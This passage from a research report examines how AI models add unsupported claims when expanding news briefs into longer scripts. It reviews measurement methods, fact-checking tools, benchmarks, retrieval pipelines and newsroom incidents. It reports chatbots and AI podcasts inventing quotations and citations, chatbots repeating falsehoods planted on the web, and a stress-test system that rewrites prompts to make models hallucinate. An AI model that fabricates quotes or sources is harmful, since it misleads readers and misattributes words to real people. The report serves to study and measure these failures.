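The evidence is mixed on which instructions and settings help. Belem and colleagues told models to keep the meaning, avoid unsupported content and preserve the level of certainty. This reduced the share of news rewrites with altered certainty from 64% to 42%, on average across five models. In the earlier study by Peters and Chin-Yee, an instruction to be accurate backfired. The findings on temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, also conflict. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer generalised conclusions at a temperature of zero, while Belem and colleagues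 found more distortion at that temperature. The first result concerns the breadth of claims and the second their certainty, so a setting could improve breadth and harm certainty.

Judging certainty is also subjective. The people who checked a sample of the sentence pairs often disagreed about which version sounded more certain, though GPT-5.4 mini matched their average view better than a typical individual did.

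### When the source never stated the caveat

Comparing a script with its source won't reveal a missing caveat if the source left it out too. Suppose Price told the reporter that age was her best guess at why the beam cracked, but the published brief states that the beam cracked because of its age. A script that repeats this is faithful to the brief but overstates what Price knew. A longer script can enlarge the mistake, for example by having one host ask how the school let the building get so old and the other blame years of neglect.

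A model that receives only a scientific abstract will often miss caution expressed later in the article. For *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an OpenAI model read about 14,000 articles from eight journals and rate how strongly each stated its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. In six of the journals, including those covering healthcare and electronics, the discussion was on average the most cautious. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections were about equally strong. No person checked the ratings, and all the journals came from one publisher.

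*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how such overstatement carries over into new text. It used 30 abstracts that described a cancer treatment favourably although the trial had found no significant benefit on its main measure. Other researchers had already rewritten each abstract in neutral terms. Twenty-two models, all now old, wrote plain-language summaries of both versions, and three models used the summaries to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Summaries of the favourable versions scored 2.5 to 4.3 points higher, depending on which model rated them. In an earlier study where cancer specialists rated the abstracts rather than summaries, the difference was only 0.7 points.

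In one pair, the favourable abstract concluded that the treatment was "at least as effective" as the alternative, while the neutral one concluded that it was "not more effective". The favourable abstract gave the statistical result, so an expert could have seen that the trial showed no clear advantage. But it left out the death rates, which were 35.4% with the treatment and 33.5% with the alternative. A model working from that abstract alone could in principle have corrected the tone, but it had no way to recover the missing death rates.

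Even an accurate copy of a scientist's sentence can mislead the public. In *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees rated research findings such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Laypeople took such unqualified statements to apply more widely than most scientists did, and found them more credible. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave even higher ratings. A scientist may leave a limit unstated because colleagues will assume it, but podcast listeners may not. A writer needs the full paper or the reporter's notes to add the missing limit.

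### When background helps

Forbidding a model to add anything would also hurt readers, who often need background that the source omits. The EBU and BBC found significant problems with missing context in 14% of all answers and 23% of Copilot's, which tended to be the shortest. When asked whether to worry about bird flu, for instance, Copilot called its spread among mammals worrying but didn't explain how the virus spreads or whether people can catch it. Peters and Chin-Yee also accept that broad statements can make science easier to follow, and that members of the public want to know what a result means for them now.

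An explanation goes too far when it turns a general fact into a claim about the particular case. A building manual can support "Damp can weaken timber", but "Damp may have weakened this beam" needs evidence about this beam, even with the "may". A script can also imply the second claim by putting the general fact straight after the news of the crack. Copilot made a similar mistake when it discussed Elon Musk's resignation as a presidential adviser together with the controversy over whether he had given a Nazi salute, wrongly implying that one had caused the other.

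Background also has to be current. Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC article when it wrote to a user that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford". The writer must not credit background to someone who didn't provide it. For example, a script that explains how engineers inspect beams should not imply that Price gave the explanation unless she did.

Claims about motives and significance need stronger support than definitions do, because a reference book won't explain why this council paid for this repair. The script can report that Marsh called the closure a blow to the school if she did, but if nobody commented on its significance, the model has no basis for calling it a blow, a scandal or a turning point.

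A model working only from the brief should attribute "the council was slow to respond" to Marsh, because the brief shows only that she said so. Keeping every attribution can make a script repetitive, and journalists leave about half their sentences unattributed, but a reporter who writes that sentence without her name may have checked the dates of the letters.

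## How unsupported additions are measured, and what the measurements show

An editor can check one script against its brief by hand. To compare models, or to learn whether longer scripts contain more inventions, researchers need a count, and most of them follow some version of the same procedure:

1. Split the output into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own, with names in place of words such as "she" and "the school".
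3. Compare each claim with a reference, such as the source text or the web.
4. Label each claim as supported or unsupported, and divide the number of supported claims by the total.

Some researchers also use a separate label for claims that the reference contradicts.

### Scoring one paragraph by hand

Suppose the brief about the gym reads:

> Hillside Primary closed its gym on 3 March after engineer Dana Price found a crack in a roof beam. The gym will stay shut for six weeks. The school has 240 pupils.

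A model asked for a longer version writes:

> Hillside Primary, which opened in 1964, has shut its gym until mid-April. Engineer Dana Price found a crack in a roof beam, which she blamed on last winter's flood. The school's 240 pupils will have PE in the dining hall.

Suppose also that the brief is online and that a local history site gives the year the school opened. The head teacher told the reporter about the dining hall, but the brief left it out. Price told the reporter that the flood had not caused the crack.

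| Claim | In the brief? | On the web? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillside Primary opened in 1964. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hillside Primary has shut its gym. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Hillside Primary gym will stay shut until mid-April. | Yes, by implication | Yes, by implication | Yes |
| Dana Price is an engineer. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dana Price found a crack in a roof beam in the Hillside Primary gym. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
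| Dana Price blamed last winter's flood for the crack in the beam. | No | No | No |
| Hillside Primary has 240 pupils. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hillside Primary's pupils will have PE in the dining hall while the gym is shut. | No | No | Yes |
| Share of claims | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 7 of 8 (87.5%) |

The model made three unsupported additions: the opening year, a claim about the dining hall, and a claim about the flood. A program that compares the paragraph with the brief flags all three, while one that searches the web accepts the opening year and flags only the other two. Only someone with the reporter's notes can tell that the dining hall claim is true and harmless, and that the flood claim falsely credits Price with a theory she rejected.

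The share of supported claims also depends on factors that have little to do with accuracy. If the program counted Price's job and her discovery as one claim instead of two, the first score would fall from 62.5% to 57%. If the model added five obvious statements, such as that people exercise in gyms, the web score would rise from 75% to 85%, although the paragraph would contain the same errors. The number of unsupported additions is therefore a more informative measure for expansion.

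### Choosing what to compare with

An evaluator has to decide in advance which reference to check the text against. For a news summary, *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) treats the article as complete and authoritative, so outside knowledge cannot override it.

Models have difficulty judging faithfulness and factuality at once. In *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) took correct summaries of news articles and inserted a short true or false description after a name. For example, they described Belfast as either "a city of the United Kingdom" or "a city in America". Their test set has 1,336 summaries, divided evenly between those with no addition, a true addition and a false addition.

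GPT-4o scored 0.46 at sorting these summaries into the three groups, on a scale (F1) where 1 is perfect and random guessing scored 0.32. The best method, in which GPT-4o checked the article first and then looked up whatever was missing in a knowledge base, scored only 0.50. The models had the most trouble with the true additions, which Qi and colleagues attribute to what the models had learned in training. Presumably a model that has learned where Belfast is can easily miss that the article never mentions it. These are old models and the insertions were artificial, but the result is a reason to be careful with studies that rely on a model to count unsupported additions.

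Two reasonable methods can also give different scores to the same kind of text. Yang and colleagues scored Llama 3.1 8B's long summaries of Wikipedia articles in two ways. In the first, GPT-4 checked each sentence against the article for errors. In the second, which they used to compare the fifths of each summary, a program estimated how strongly each piece of the article implied each claim and kept the highest estimate. For articles of about 8,000 tokens, the first method gave 86.8%, while the second gave an average of about 0.70. The second method may score a claim too low if it combines facts from two places, because no single piece of the article implies the whole claim. A 70% score in one paper may therefore describe text as faithful as an 87% score in another.

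The rate of hallucination can look very low when people check articles against public information. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025), a study of using models to write news, describes a manual review of 983 generated articles. About 3% showed signs of hallucination. Three quarters of those contained suspicious details that the reviewers could neither confirm nor refute, and the rest contradicted known facts. This is some evidence that models can write news with few obvious falsehoods. But the figure counts articles rather than claims, and the reviewers were not looking for true details that were missing from the source. They could also have missed inventions that did not look suspicious.

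### How well automatic checkers agree with people

Researchers have automated the procedure to save time. Three well-known programs all start by having a language model split the text into claims, but they look for support in different places:

- **FActScore** (2023) compares each claim with a single Wikipedia page.
- **SAFE** (2024) makes each claim self-contained, discards claims it judges irrelevant and runs about five Google searches for each of the rest.
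- **BAFE** (2025), which Zhao and colleagues built for their study of length, runs a single Google search, on a self-contained version of the claim, if Wikipedia doesn't support it.

Zhao and colleagues compared the three on 786 claims from biographies. Three people with full internet access judged each claim, and the majority verdict served as the correct answer.

| Program | Agreement with people | Cost per text | Time per text |
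|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 69.97% | $0.02 | 40 seconds |
| SAFE | 84.48% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.31% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

FActScore often rejected true claims because the evidence was on a different page. For example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty mentioned that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. This isn't on Flaherty's Wikipedia page, but it is on the film's page. FActScore also judged claims such as "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" without any indication of which film they referred to. SAFE avoids both problems, but many of its searches returned the same results, and the short extracts that Google displays often lacked context. According to Zhao and colleagues, that is why BAFE did better with fewer searches.

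The designers of the winning program ran this comparison, and it includes no one else's results. It also put FActScore at a disadvantage, because FActScore checks claims against a particular Wikipedia page, while the human judges could look anywhere. Biographies suit all three programs because Wikipedia and Google cover people well.

At 89% agreement, BAFE's judgments would differ from people's on roughly ten claims in a podcast script with 90. If nine of the claims were false, an editor couldn't rely on BAFE to find them. The program is more useful for comparing averages over hundreds of texts, as long as it makes similar mistakes on all of them.

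These programs also measure factuality, so they would accept the school's opening year. A researcher studying expansion would have to replace Wikipedia and Google with the source text. This should make the programs faster and cheaper, since a 150-word brief needs no searching.

Web searches are least useful for new events. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) used 92 news stories containing false claims, which two models wrote from prompts such as one for a story about Kobe Bryant rejoining the Lakers. Models that checked the stories claim by claim left a significant proportion of claims undecided, even with retrieved documents. A press release about yesterday's announcement would cause the same difficulty, because a true detail may not have been published anywhere else yet.

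### Tests that ask models to expand a text

Few researchers have tested expansion directly. *LCFO* (Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Meta, calls it "summary expansion" and defines it as generating a much longer document that keeps the essential elements of a short one and the logical structure connecting them.

Human writers first summarised 252 documents, which averaged about 5,000 words, at three lengths. Three models, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Llama 3.1, then expanded summaries of 102 of the documents back to roughly the original length. Ten data analysts rated the 306 expanded texts, and each text received three ratings. They rated coverage of the summary's main ideas, coherence, richness of detail, creativity, interest and avoidance of repetition.

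GPT-4o mini's expansions averaged an overall rating of 6.4 out of 10, compared with 7.5 for its summaries at a fifth of the original length. The larger Llama model averaged 4.5 for expansions and 6.3 for summaries. The gap suggests that these models were worse at expanding than at summarising, but it is only a rough guide because different people rated the two tasks and the summaries came from a wider range of documents.

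The ratings don't measure how much the models invented. Costa-jussà and colleagues left out news, legal, political and Wikipedia texts because they considered fact-dense subjects less suitable for expansion, given the risk of hallucination. Most of the remaining documents were stories, books and television transcripts, where invention does little harm, although 25 were scientific articles. None of the six criteria specifically penalises unsupported additions, and an invented detail could raise the ratings for richness, creativity and interest.

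A newer test comes much closer to measuring invention. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents write full versions of 51 papers from leading conferences, all published in 2025 or later. For each paper, the agents received an overview, averaging 463 words, and the original's figures, tables, references and section headings, plus its code where available. The researchers then compared each new paper with the original, which serves a purpose similar to that of a reporting record.

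GPT-5.4 extracted the claims and labeled each one as supported by the original, contradicted by it, or "neutral", meaning absent from it but reasonable. An agent with access to the original's files then rechecked the claims labeled contradicted and cleared any that had been flagged by mistake. The final count included only major contradictions, such as wrong numbers, fabricated results and incorrect descriptions of methods.

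Anthropic's Claude Code averaged more than ten of these per paper, and OpenAI's Codex about three. But Claude Code covered the original's content better, scoring 3.86 out of 5 when running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 3.59 for Codex on GPT-5.4. Better coverage came with more errors, which fits the pattern in studies of length, although two products are too few to establish a general rule. Claude Code was also the agent that cleared false alarms, so if it favoured its own writing, the true gap in errors would be even wider.

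The counts probably understate how much the agents added. The second check could clear a claim the first had wrongly flagged, but couldn't find a contradiction the first had missed. Many of the neutral claims were presumably unsupported additions too. If an overview didn't explain why the researchers chose a dataset and the agent made up a plausible reason, the claim would count as neutral unless the original gave a different reason. Such additions matter less in a research paper, where some general background is normal, than in a news story, where a plausible but invented motive is a serious error.

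Miyai and colleagues didn't simply have a model grade the papers because, in earlier research, AI reviewers tended to give higher scores to papers with more severe fabrications. Ratings of overall quality, like those for Meta's expansions, are therefore a poor substitute for counting unsupported claims.

### What happened with podcasts and news answers

In December 2025, The Washington Post launched an app feature that makes personalised podcasts from its journalism. *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025) reports that staff found several errors in less than 48 hours. These included mispronunciations, invented or misattributed quotations, and commentary that presented a source's view as the newspaper's own.

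The company knew about the problem before the launch. Tani (2025), in *'Iterate through'*, reports that between 68% and 84% of scripts failed in three rounds of internal testing. The reviewers advised that more small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much "without introducing more risk". The product team still recommended releasing the podcast with a label warning of possible errors, and a spokesperson pointed out that it was a test version.

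Testers decided only whether a script was publishable, and the company told them to fail any script they had doubts about. The published figures don't separate invented quotations from other faults, so the high failure rate doesn't mean that most scripts contained inventions.

The scripts may not have been expansions either, since a short script made from a full-length article is closer to a summary. The Post's head of product told NPR that one model turns a story into a short audio script and a second model checks it for accuracy (Chappell, 2025, *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*). Models still invented quotations, and the second model did not catch them all.

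The EBU and BBC study of chatbots has far more ratings. Journalists reviewed the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them, according to DW, one of the broadcasters that took part. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Problems with sources were the most common, found in 31% of answers, and 20% had significant problems with accuracy.

The figure for sources includes answers that cite no page as well as claims that the cited page doesn't support, so it isn't a rate of unsupported additions. Gemini raised the average considerably because 72% of its answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with no more than 24% for any of the other three chatbots.

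The results for quotations are more relevant. Of the 1,053 answers that quoted someone directly, 12% had significant errors in the quotations. The rate was 4% for Copilot, which quoted people least often, and 20% for Gemini. When the BBC asked why Birmingham's refuse collectors had gone on strike, Perplexity gave two quotations that the journalists couldn't find anywhere. It also changed the union leader's real statement that members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts" to "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". The real words were in the article it cited, so a lack of material can't explain that error.

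Chatbots seem to be improving. Among answers to the BBC's own questions, the share with any significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025. The comparison is rough because the BBC evaluated only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, and some of its methods changed. The first round also used paid versions of some chatbots, while the second used free ones, so the improvement may be larger than it looks.

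Over the same period, refusals fell from 3% of the chatbots' answers in the BBC's first round to 0.5% in the international study. A BBC journalist who reviewed one of Gemini's answers wrote that it "tries to fill the gap with explanation" when the accurate answer would have been "we don't know".

The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still using the 2025 figures in its campaigning (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). By then, 10% of respondents to the Reuters Institute's annual survey were using chatbots for news, up from 7% the year before.

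Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, put 2,100 factual questions to six newer chatbots, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, over two weeks in February 2026. The questions came from BBC News reports published the same day. The study can show whether a chatbot gets a new fact right, but it wasn't designed to count what the chatbot adds around that fact.

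### Benchmarks that supply the documents

In a news test, a chatbot searches the web, so researchers can't be sure what it read. Benchmarks that supply the documents remove this uncertainty. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) tested models on a collection of documents about 128,000 tokens long, or very roughly 100,000 words. The test had 150 questions whose answers were in the collection and 150 "trap" questions about facts that were not.

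| Model | Correct when the fact was there | Invented an answer when it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 96.7% | 2.1% |
| GLM-4.6 | 93.8% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 92.7% | 15.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95.1% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.3% | 38.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was almost as good as GLM-4.5 at finding facts, but it invented answers about eight times as often. A newsroom that tests only how accurately models find facts in its documents could easily choose the one that invents more.

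*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports the lowest rate at which each of 35 models invented answers across the settings tested. With about 32,000 tokens of documents, only seven models invented answers to fewer than 10% of the trap questions, and 17 invented answers to more than 25%. Most models did worse with more documents. Larger models were not reliably better, and the researchers conclude that resistance to invention comes largely from training. The models with the lowest rates were open models from 2025, so today's leading systems may well do better.

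These benchmarks still reveal little about expansion. A model can correctly answer a trap question in one sentence by saying that the documents don't contain the fact, but it can't fill a 900-word script that way. The documents in these tests are also hundreds of times longer than a news brief, so the main difficulty is finding one fact among many.

Summarising tests have a different limitation, which is that the model can always stop before it runs out of facts. *FaithBench* (2024) still suggests that short sources lead to more hallucination, since most models produced proportionally fewer unwanted hallucinations as the passages got longer. The researchers read a sample of the hallucinations from short passages and found that models had often added information that was hard to verify even with outside knowledge. Few of the passages were longer than 400 words, so the trend applies mainly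 to differences among short texts.

Researchers trying to provoke hallucinations have also found short sources useful. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which one model repeatedly rewrites a prompt to make another model hallucinate. Two of the rewriting model's most common strategies were shortening the material in the prompt and removing instructions to verify. It added a request for detail beyond the source in only 0.42% of rewrites. When GPT-3.5 Turbo made such a request, it usually did so by adding the word "elaborate". These frequencies don't show how well each strategy worked.

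### What a direct test would involve

A direct test would keep the source text fixed, vary only the requested length, and count the unsupported additions. Researchers would then repeat it with the full reporting record in the prompt. If the additions disappeared, that would mean a lack of material had caused them.

The earlier example of the 150-word brief, where a model had 45 legitimate claims to draw on, gives a prediction to test. If a script needs one claim for every 10 words, the number of unsupported additions in a script of L words should be

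max(0, L/10 − 45)

which means zero up to 450 words and one more for every 10 words after that:

| Requested length | Claims needed | Predicted additions with the brief alone | Predicted additions with the full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 words | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 words | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 450 words | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| 600 words | 60 | 15 | 0 |
| 900 words | 90 | 45 | 0 |

These numbers assume that a model uses all its legitimate material before it starts to guess, and that a lack of material is the only cause of additions. Real results would differ. If a model added a motive or a quotation even to the 150-word version, the cause would more likely be a habit learned in training than a lack of material. If additions increased with length even when the model had the full record, length itself would be part of the cause.

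The test would need to control for length, because the record might be a hundred times as long as the brief and most models invent more when they have more text to search. A third version of the prompt could therefore contain the brief and a record of an unrelated story that is as long as the original record. The original record would also have to be new or unpublished, because a model that had seen it in training could reproduce details that the brief leaves out.

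Researchers should also measure the actual length of each output. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), prompts for concise answers seemed to produce more faithful text than prompts for verbose ones, but the verbose prompts did better when the researchers adjusted for answer length. Without this adjustment, a study comparing two prompts could mistake an effect of length for an effect of wording.

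People would have to do at least some of the labelling, without knowing which prompt had produced each text. For each addition the brief didn't support, they would check whether the record confirmed it, contradicted it or didn't mention it. This would show how often a model's guesses are right, which can't be learned from the brief alone.

No published study seems to have done all of this, though several have done parts of it. Zhao and colleagues varied the length but gave the model no source. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for summaries of about 50, 200 and 800 words from Wikipedia text of about 6,000 tokens, but the source always contained far more than the model needed. Miyai and colleagues had a short overview and a full original to check against, but they didn't vary the length or give the agents the original.

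Meta's benchmark pairs every summary with its full source document, so it already contains much of what a direct test needs. A researcher could expand the summaries of factual documents that Costa-jussà and colleagues left out, check each addition against the document, and repeat the task with the document in the prompt. The benchmark's creators acknowledge that some of those documents may be in the models' training data.

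News would be harder to test because reporters' notes can contain confidential sources, and publishers rarely release them. Researchers could use public meetings instead. A council often issues a short notice after a meeting and later publishes a full transcript or recording, so the notice could serve as the source text and the transcript as the record.

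## Supplying more material through retrieval and archives

When a model invents details because its source text has run out, an editor can give it more material. The simplest way is to paste more documents into the prompt. Retrieval-augmented generation automates this by searching a collection for relevant passages and giving them to the model before it writes. Most such tools answer questions, but the same procedure could find material for a podcast script about a closed school gym.

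### From a folder of documents to a cited sentence

Suppose the reporter who covered the gym has a folder of interview transcripts, emails and notes. The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the documents into passages and index them.
2. Turn each gap in the script into a search query.
3. Find the passages that best match each query and rank them.
4. Give the top passages to the model.
5. Have the model write, with a link from each claim to the passage that supports it.

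Splitting a source into passages, the first step in retrieval, can separate a claim from its caveat. According to Chivers (2025), in *Lenfest AI Collaborative and Fellowship Program*, the Philadelphia Inquirer's archive assistant, Dewey, divides articles into passages of about 512 tokens, or roughly 380 words. Neighbouring passages overlap by about 20%, so a sentence near a boundary keeps some of its context. This works well for short articles. But if the engineer, Dana Price, says the age she gave is only her best guess and then talks about old timber for five minutes, the later passages will contain her explanation without her doubt.

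To index a passage, a program converts it into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts each query in the same way and compares the two lists, often by their cosine similarity:

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The query's list is q and the passage's is p. The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line adjusts for the size of the numbers. The closer the result is to 1, the more alike the texts are. The makers of a prototype chatbot for IWAC, a research archive on Islam in West Africa, point out that such a search can relate "hajj" to "pilgrimage", which a search for exact words would miss. However, a passage can be on the right subject and still be poor evidence. The query "What cracked the beam?" may match a parent's theory about last winter's flood better than it matches Price's reasons for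 rejecting that theory.

Queries are hard to write without knowing what the collection contains. In *Epstein Files Engine*, Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues (2026) describe this problem for reporters new to a story, because keyword search works better with knowledge they don't yet have. A model that writes its own queries has the same difficulty. It may also build a guess into the query, as in "How did the flood damage the beam?", and retrieve only passages that mention a flood.

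The ranking step can pick the wrong Dana Price. Early versions of Dewey confused people with similar names, so its developers added strict filters for date and author. Dewey also gives extra weight to recent articles, which helps with a running story but could rank the one old article that gives the year a school opened too low.

Even with the right passages in front of it, a model may write from memory. Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert (2025), in *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom*, tested three small open models on two collections. One held 64 articles and reports on the environmental impact of AI, and the other held 292 documents about Donald Trump's golf course in Aberdeen, Scotland. Each model planned its own searches and wrote a report on each line of inquiry. The researchers then checked the reports claim by claim, giving one point for a minor hallucination, two for a major one and three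 for a critical one. The table shows the average number of points per report:

| Model | AI and the environment | Golf course |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.83 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.57 | Not tested (too little memory) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 22.50 | 1.50 |

When GPT-OSS wrote about AI and the environment, it often referred to documents and facts that its searches had not found. The researchers suspect this happened because its training data covered that subject well but barely covered the golf course. Two collections are too few to confirm this, especially since they also differed in other ways. If the explanation is right, a model may be more likely to depart from its documents on a well-known subject than on an obscure one, although its guesses about the well-known subject will more often be true.

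The model adds the links in the last step. Every citation in the reports by Qwen and GPT-OSS led to a real passage, but about 10% of Gemma's did not. Commercial products have been less reliable. OECD's *AI Search Engines Fabricate News Citations, Undermining Publishers* (2025) summarises a study in which AI search tools gave incorrect or fabricated information in most cases.

Errors can also enter after the search, when the system merges its separate reports into one. The system could not correct earlier mistakes at this step, and Qwen, the most reliable model, added two severe hallucinations and an invalid citation to the golf course summary. An expanded article would need a similar step, because a writer has to turn dozens of retrieved facts into continuous prose. *Data Journalist Agent* (2026) describes a system that turns raw data into illustrated articles and addresses this problem with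 a final check, which links every claim in the finished page to the data, code or other material behind it.

### When the passages don't settle the question

A search can work perfectly and still return too little. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the context for a question as sufficient if some plausible answer follows from the passages provided. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't enough to say which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. If the passages add that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the context becomes sufficient.

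Applying the definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a program can do it before the model writes anything. Given one worked example, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. At that accuracy, a program that checked the material for each of the 45 unsupported claims in the gym script would misjudge about three.

Joren and colleagues then looked at how models behaved with and without retrieved passages. The models answered more questions correctly with retrieval, but they also declined fewer questions:

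| Model | Questions declined without retrieval | Questions declined with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this fall is desirable, since a model should decline less often when the retrieved passages contain the answer. But when the passages were insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The researchers suggest that having any material makes a model more confident. An editor who supplies a folder of loosely related documents could therefore get a less cautious script than the brief alone would produce.

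The larger models also answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Sometimes a model had learned the answer in training, sometimes the passages supplied the one fact it was missing, and sometimes it could guess a yes-or-no answer by luck. The researchers therefore use both the classifier and the model's own confidence to decide when it should abstain, and don't recommend blocking every answer that lacks sufficient context. However, their questions were about public facts. A model is much less likely to guess correctly what an engineer told a reporter, so blocking makes more sense in news writing than in answering questions about public facts.

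These models are old, and later ones varied widely on the benchmark with trap questions. In the tests by Hagar and colleagues, Qwen and GPT-OSS reliably reported when a search had found no relevant documents. But an empty result is easier for a model to recognise than ten passages about roof beams that don't include the cause of this beam's crack. The newer tests also don't measure how often a current model fills such a gap in a long script.

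### The open web, the archive and the reporting record

The choice of collection matters at least as much as the quality of the search. An editor expanding the gym story could use three:

| Collection | What it can add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The open web | When the school opened, how engineers inspect beams | Anyone can publish a false claim, and some of those claims come from other models |
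| The outlet's published archive | Earlier repairs at the school, past council budgets | Published stories may leave out the same things as the brief |
| The reporting record | Price's exact words, her doubts, her reasons for rejecting the flood theory | It contains material the outlet can't or shouldn't publish |

The data processing inequality makes the difference exact. As before, R is the reporting record, S the brief, M the model and Y the script, and now D is the set of retrieved passages. If Y depends on R only through S, D and M, the limit on what the script can reveal about the reporting becomes

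I(R;Y|M) ≤ I(R;S|M) + I(R;D|S,M)

The last term, which is new, measures how much the passages reveal about the record to someone who already has the brief and the model's knowledge. In the earlier example of the reopening date, the brief gave the week but not whether the gym would reopen on the Monday or the Thursday. The council's email to the reporter supplies that missing bit, while ten old stories about the school's sports days do not.

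#### False statements on the open web

A web search can find good background, but it can also find text that another model invented. In July 2025, for example, India's Economic Times covered an AI-generated video, released by Donald Trump, that showed the arrest of Barack Obama. The article included an invented quote in which Nina Jankowicz, an American expert on disinformation, called the video "political disinformation at its worst".

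Jankowicz had never spoken to the newspaper. According to Dawes (2025), in *Why this Indian newsroom AI story scandal should terrify readers*, she pointed this out on Bluesky a day after the article appeared. She had seen the quotation spread from the Economic Times to MSN and then into the output of AI tools, which presented it as real. She called this a "perfect AI Ourobouros", after the mythical snake that eats its own tail.

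The first-hand account is therefore Jankowicz's own post, which Dawes quotes. It is good evidence that the quotation was false, since she knows whom she has spoken to. The evidence about the rest is thinner. Dawes doesn't name the AI tools that repeated the quotation or show their answers, and he only infers, though reasonably, that a model wrote it in the first place. The Economic Times later removed the quotation without a correction or an apology. Dawes's column came out on 8 August, only weeks after the article, and developers rarely train and release a model that quickly, so the tools probably found the words by searching the web.

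Under Joren and colleagues' definition, the article provided sufficient context for the question "What did Jankowicz say about the video?" The definition deliberately allows passages that contain a wrong answer. A chatbot could have quoted the article exactly and linked to it correctly and still misinformed the reader.

People also plant false material on purpose. In February 2026, a BBC journalist published a blog post full of invented facts, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews soon repeated them (OECD, *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog*, 2026). In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims spread by Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 sites. According to Lawfare, the chatbots repeated the claims as fact a third of the time and often cited Pravda articles. The rate for ordinary questions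 should be far lower, because NewsGuard chose claims the network was already promoting.

Retrieval may be especially likely to return unreliable pages for local stories, because few reliable pages cover them. If a single content farm has written about Hillside Primary's gym, its article could be the top result for every query.

#### What an archive repeats

An outlet's own archive is safer because editors have already checked the stories in it. For example, a podcast script could draw on the archive to mention that the council postponed repairs to the school roof two years ago, which may be the most useful background in the script.

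But an archive helps little with what reporters leave out. Suppose the local paper ran three stories about the gym, each stating that the beam cracked because of its age, and all three relied on one interview in which Price offered age as her best guess. A model that retrieves the stories would appear to have three sources for the claim. It would probably state the claim more confidently than before and link accurately to all three stories.

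The index can also be out of date. If a program indexed The New York Times's article with the invented Poilievre quotation before the newspaper corrected it, and didn't index it again, the index would still contain the false version. It could also contain statements that were true when published but no longer are, such as a 2006 report that a vaccine trial is under way.

#### What only the record can add

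Only the record contains what the reporter learned but didn't publish. It has Price's comment that she wouldn't want her own children under the beam, which could replace an invented quotation and would be better. It also has her doubts about the cause.

In the earlier example, a 900-word script needed 90 claims, and the 150-word brief, with legitimate additions, supported 45 of them. Suppose the archive supports 10 of the missing 45 and the record supports 40:

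| Material given to the model | Supported claims | Script length at one claim per 10 words |
|---|---|---|
| Brief alone | 45 | 450 words |
| Brief and archive | 55 | 550 words |
| Brief and reporting record | 85 | 850 words |

The last five claims have no support even in the record. One might name the building firm, though the council hasn't chosen one yet. The editor cuts all five and accepts a script of about 850 words.

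This assumes that the search finds everything. If dividing the documents, writing the queries, ranking the passages and reading them each lose 5% of the useful claims, about 33 of the 40 reach the script (40 × 0.95⁴), enough for 780 words. The model may fill the other 70 words with unsupported claims.

For a small story, the editor could skip the search. A 40-minute interview comes to about 6,000 words, and many current models can read that and the rest of the reporter's notes in a single prompt. This avoids the first three steps and their possible errors. It doesn't guarantee faithful writing, because most of the models in the 35-model test invented more answers as the supplied documents grew longer. But even the smallest collection of documents in that test was several times longer than one interview, and at least as long as most reporters' notes on a local story.

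### What newsrooms have built

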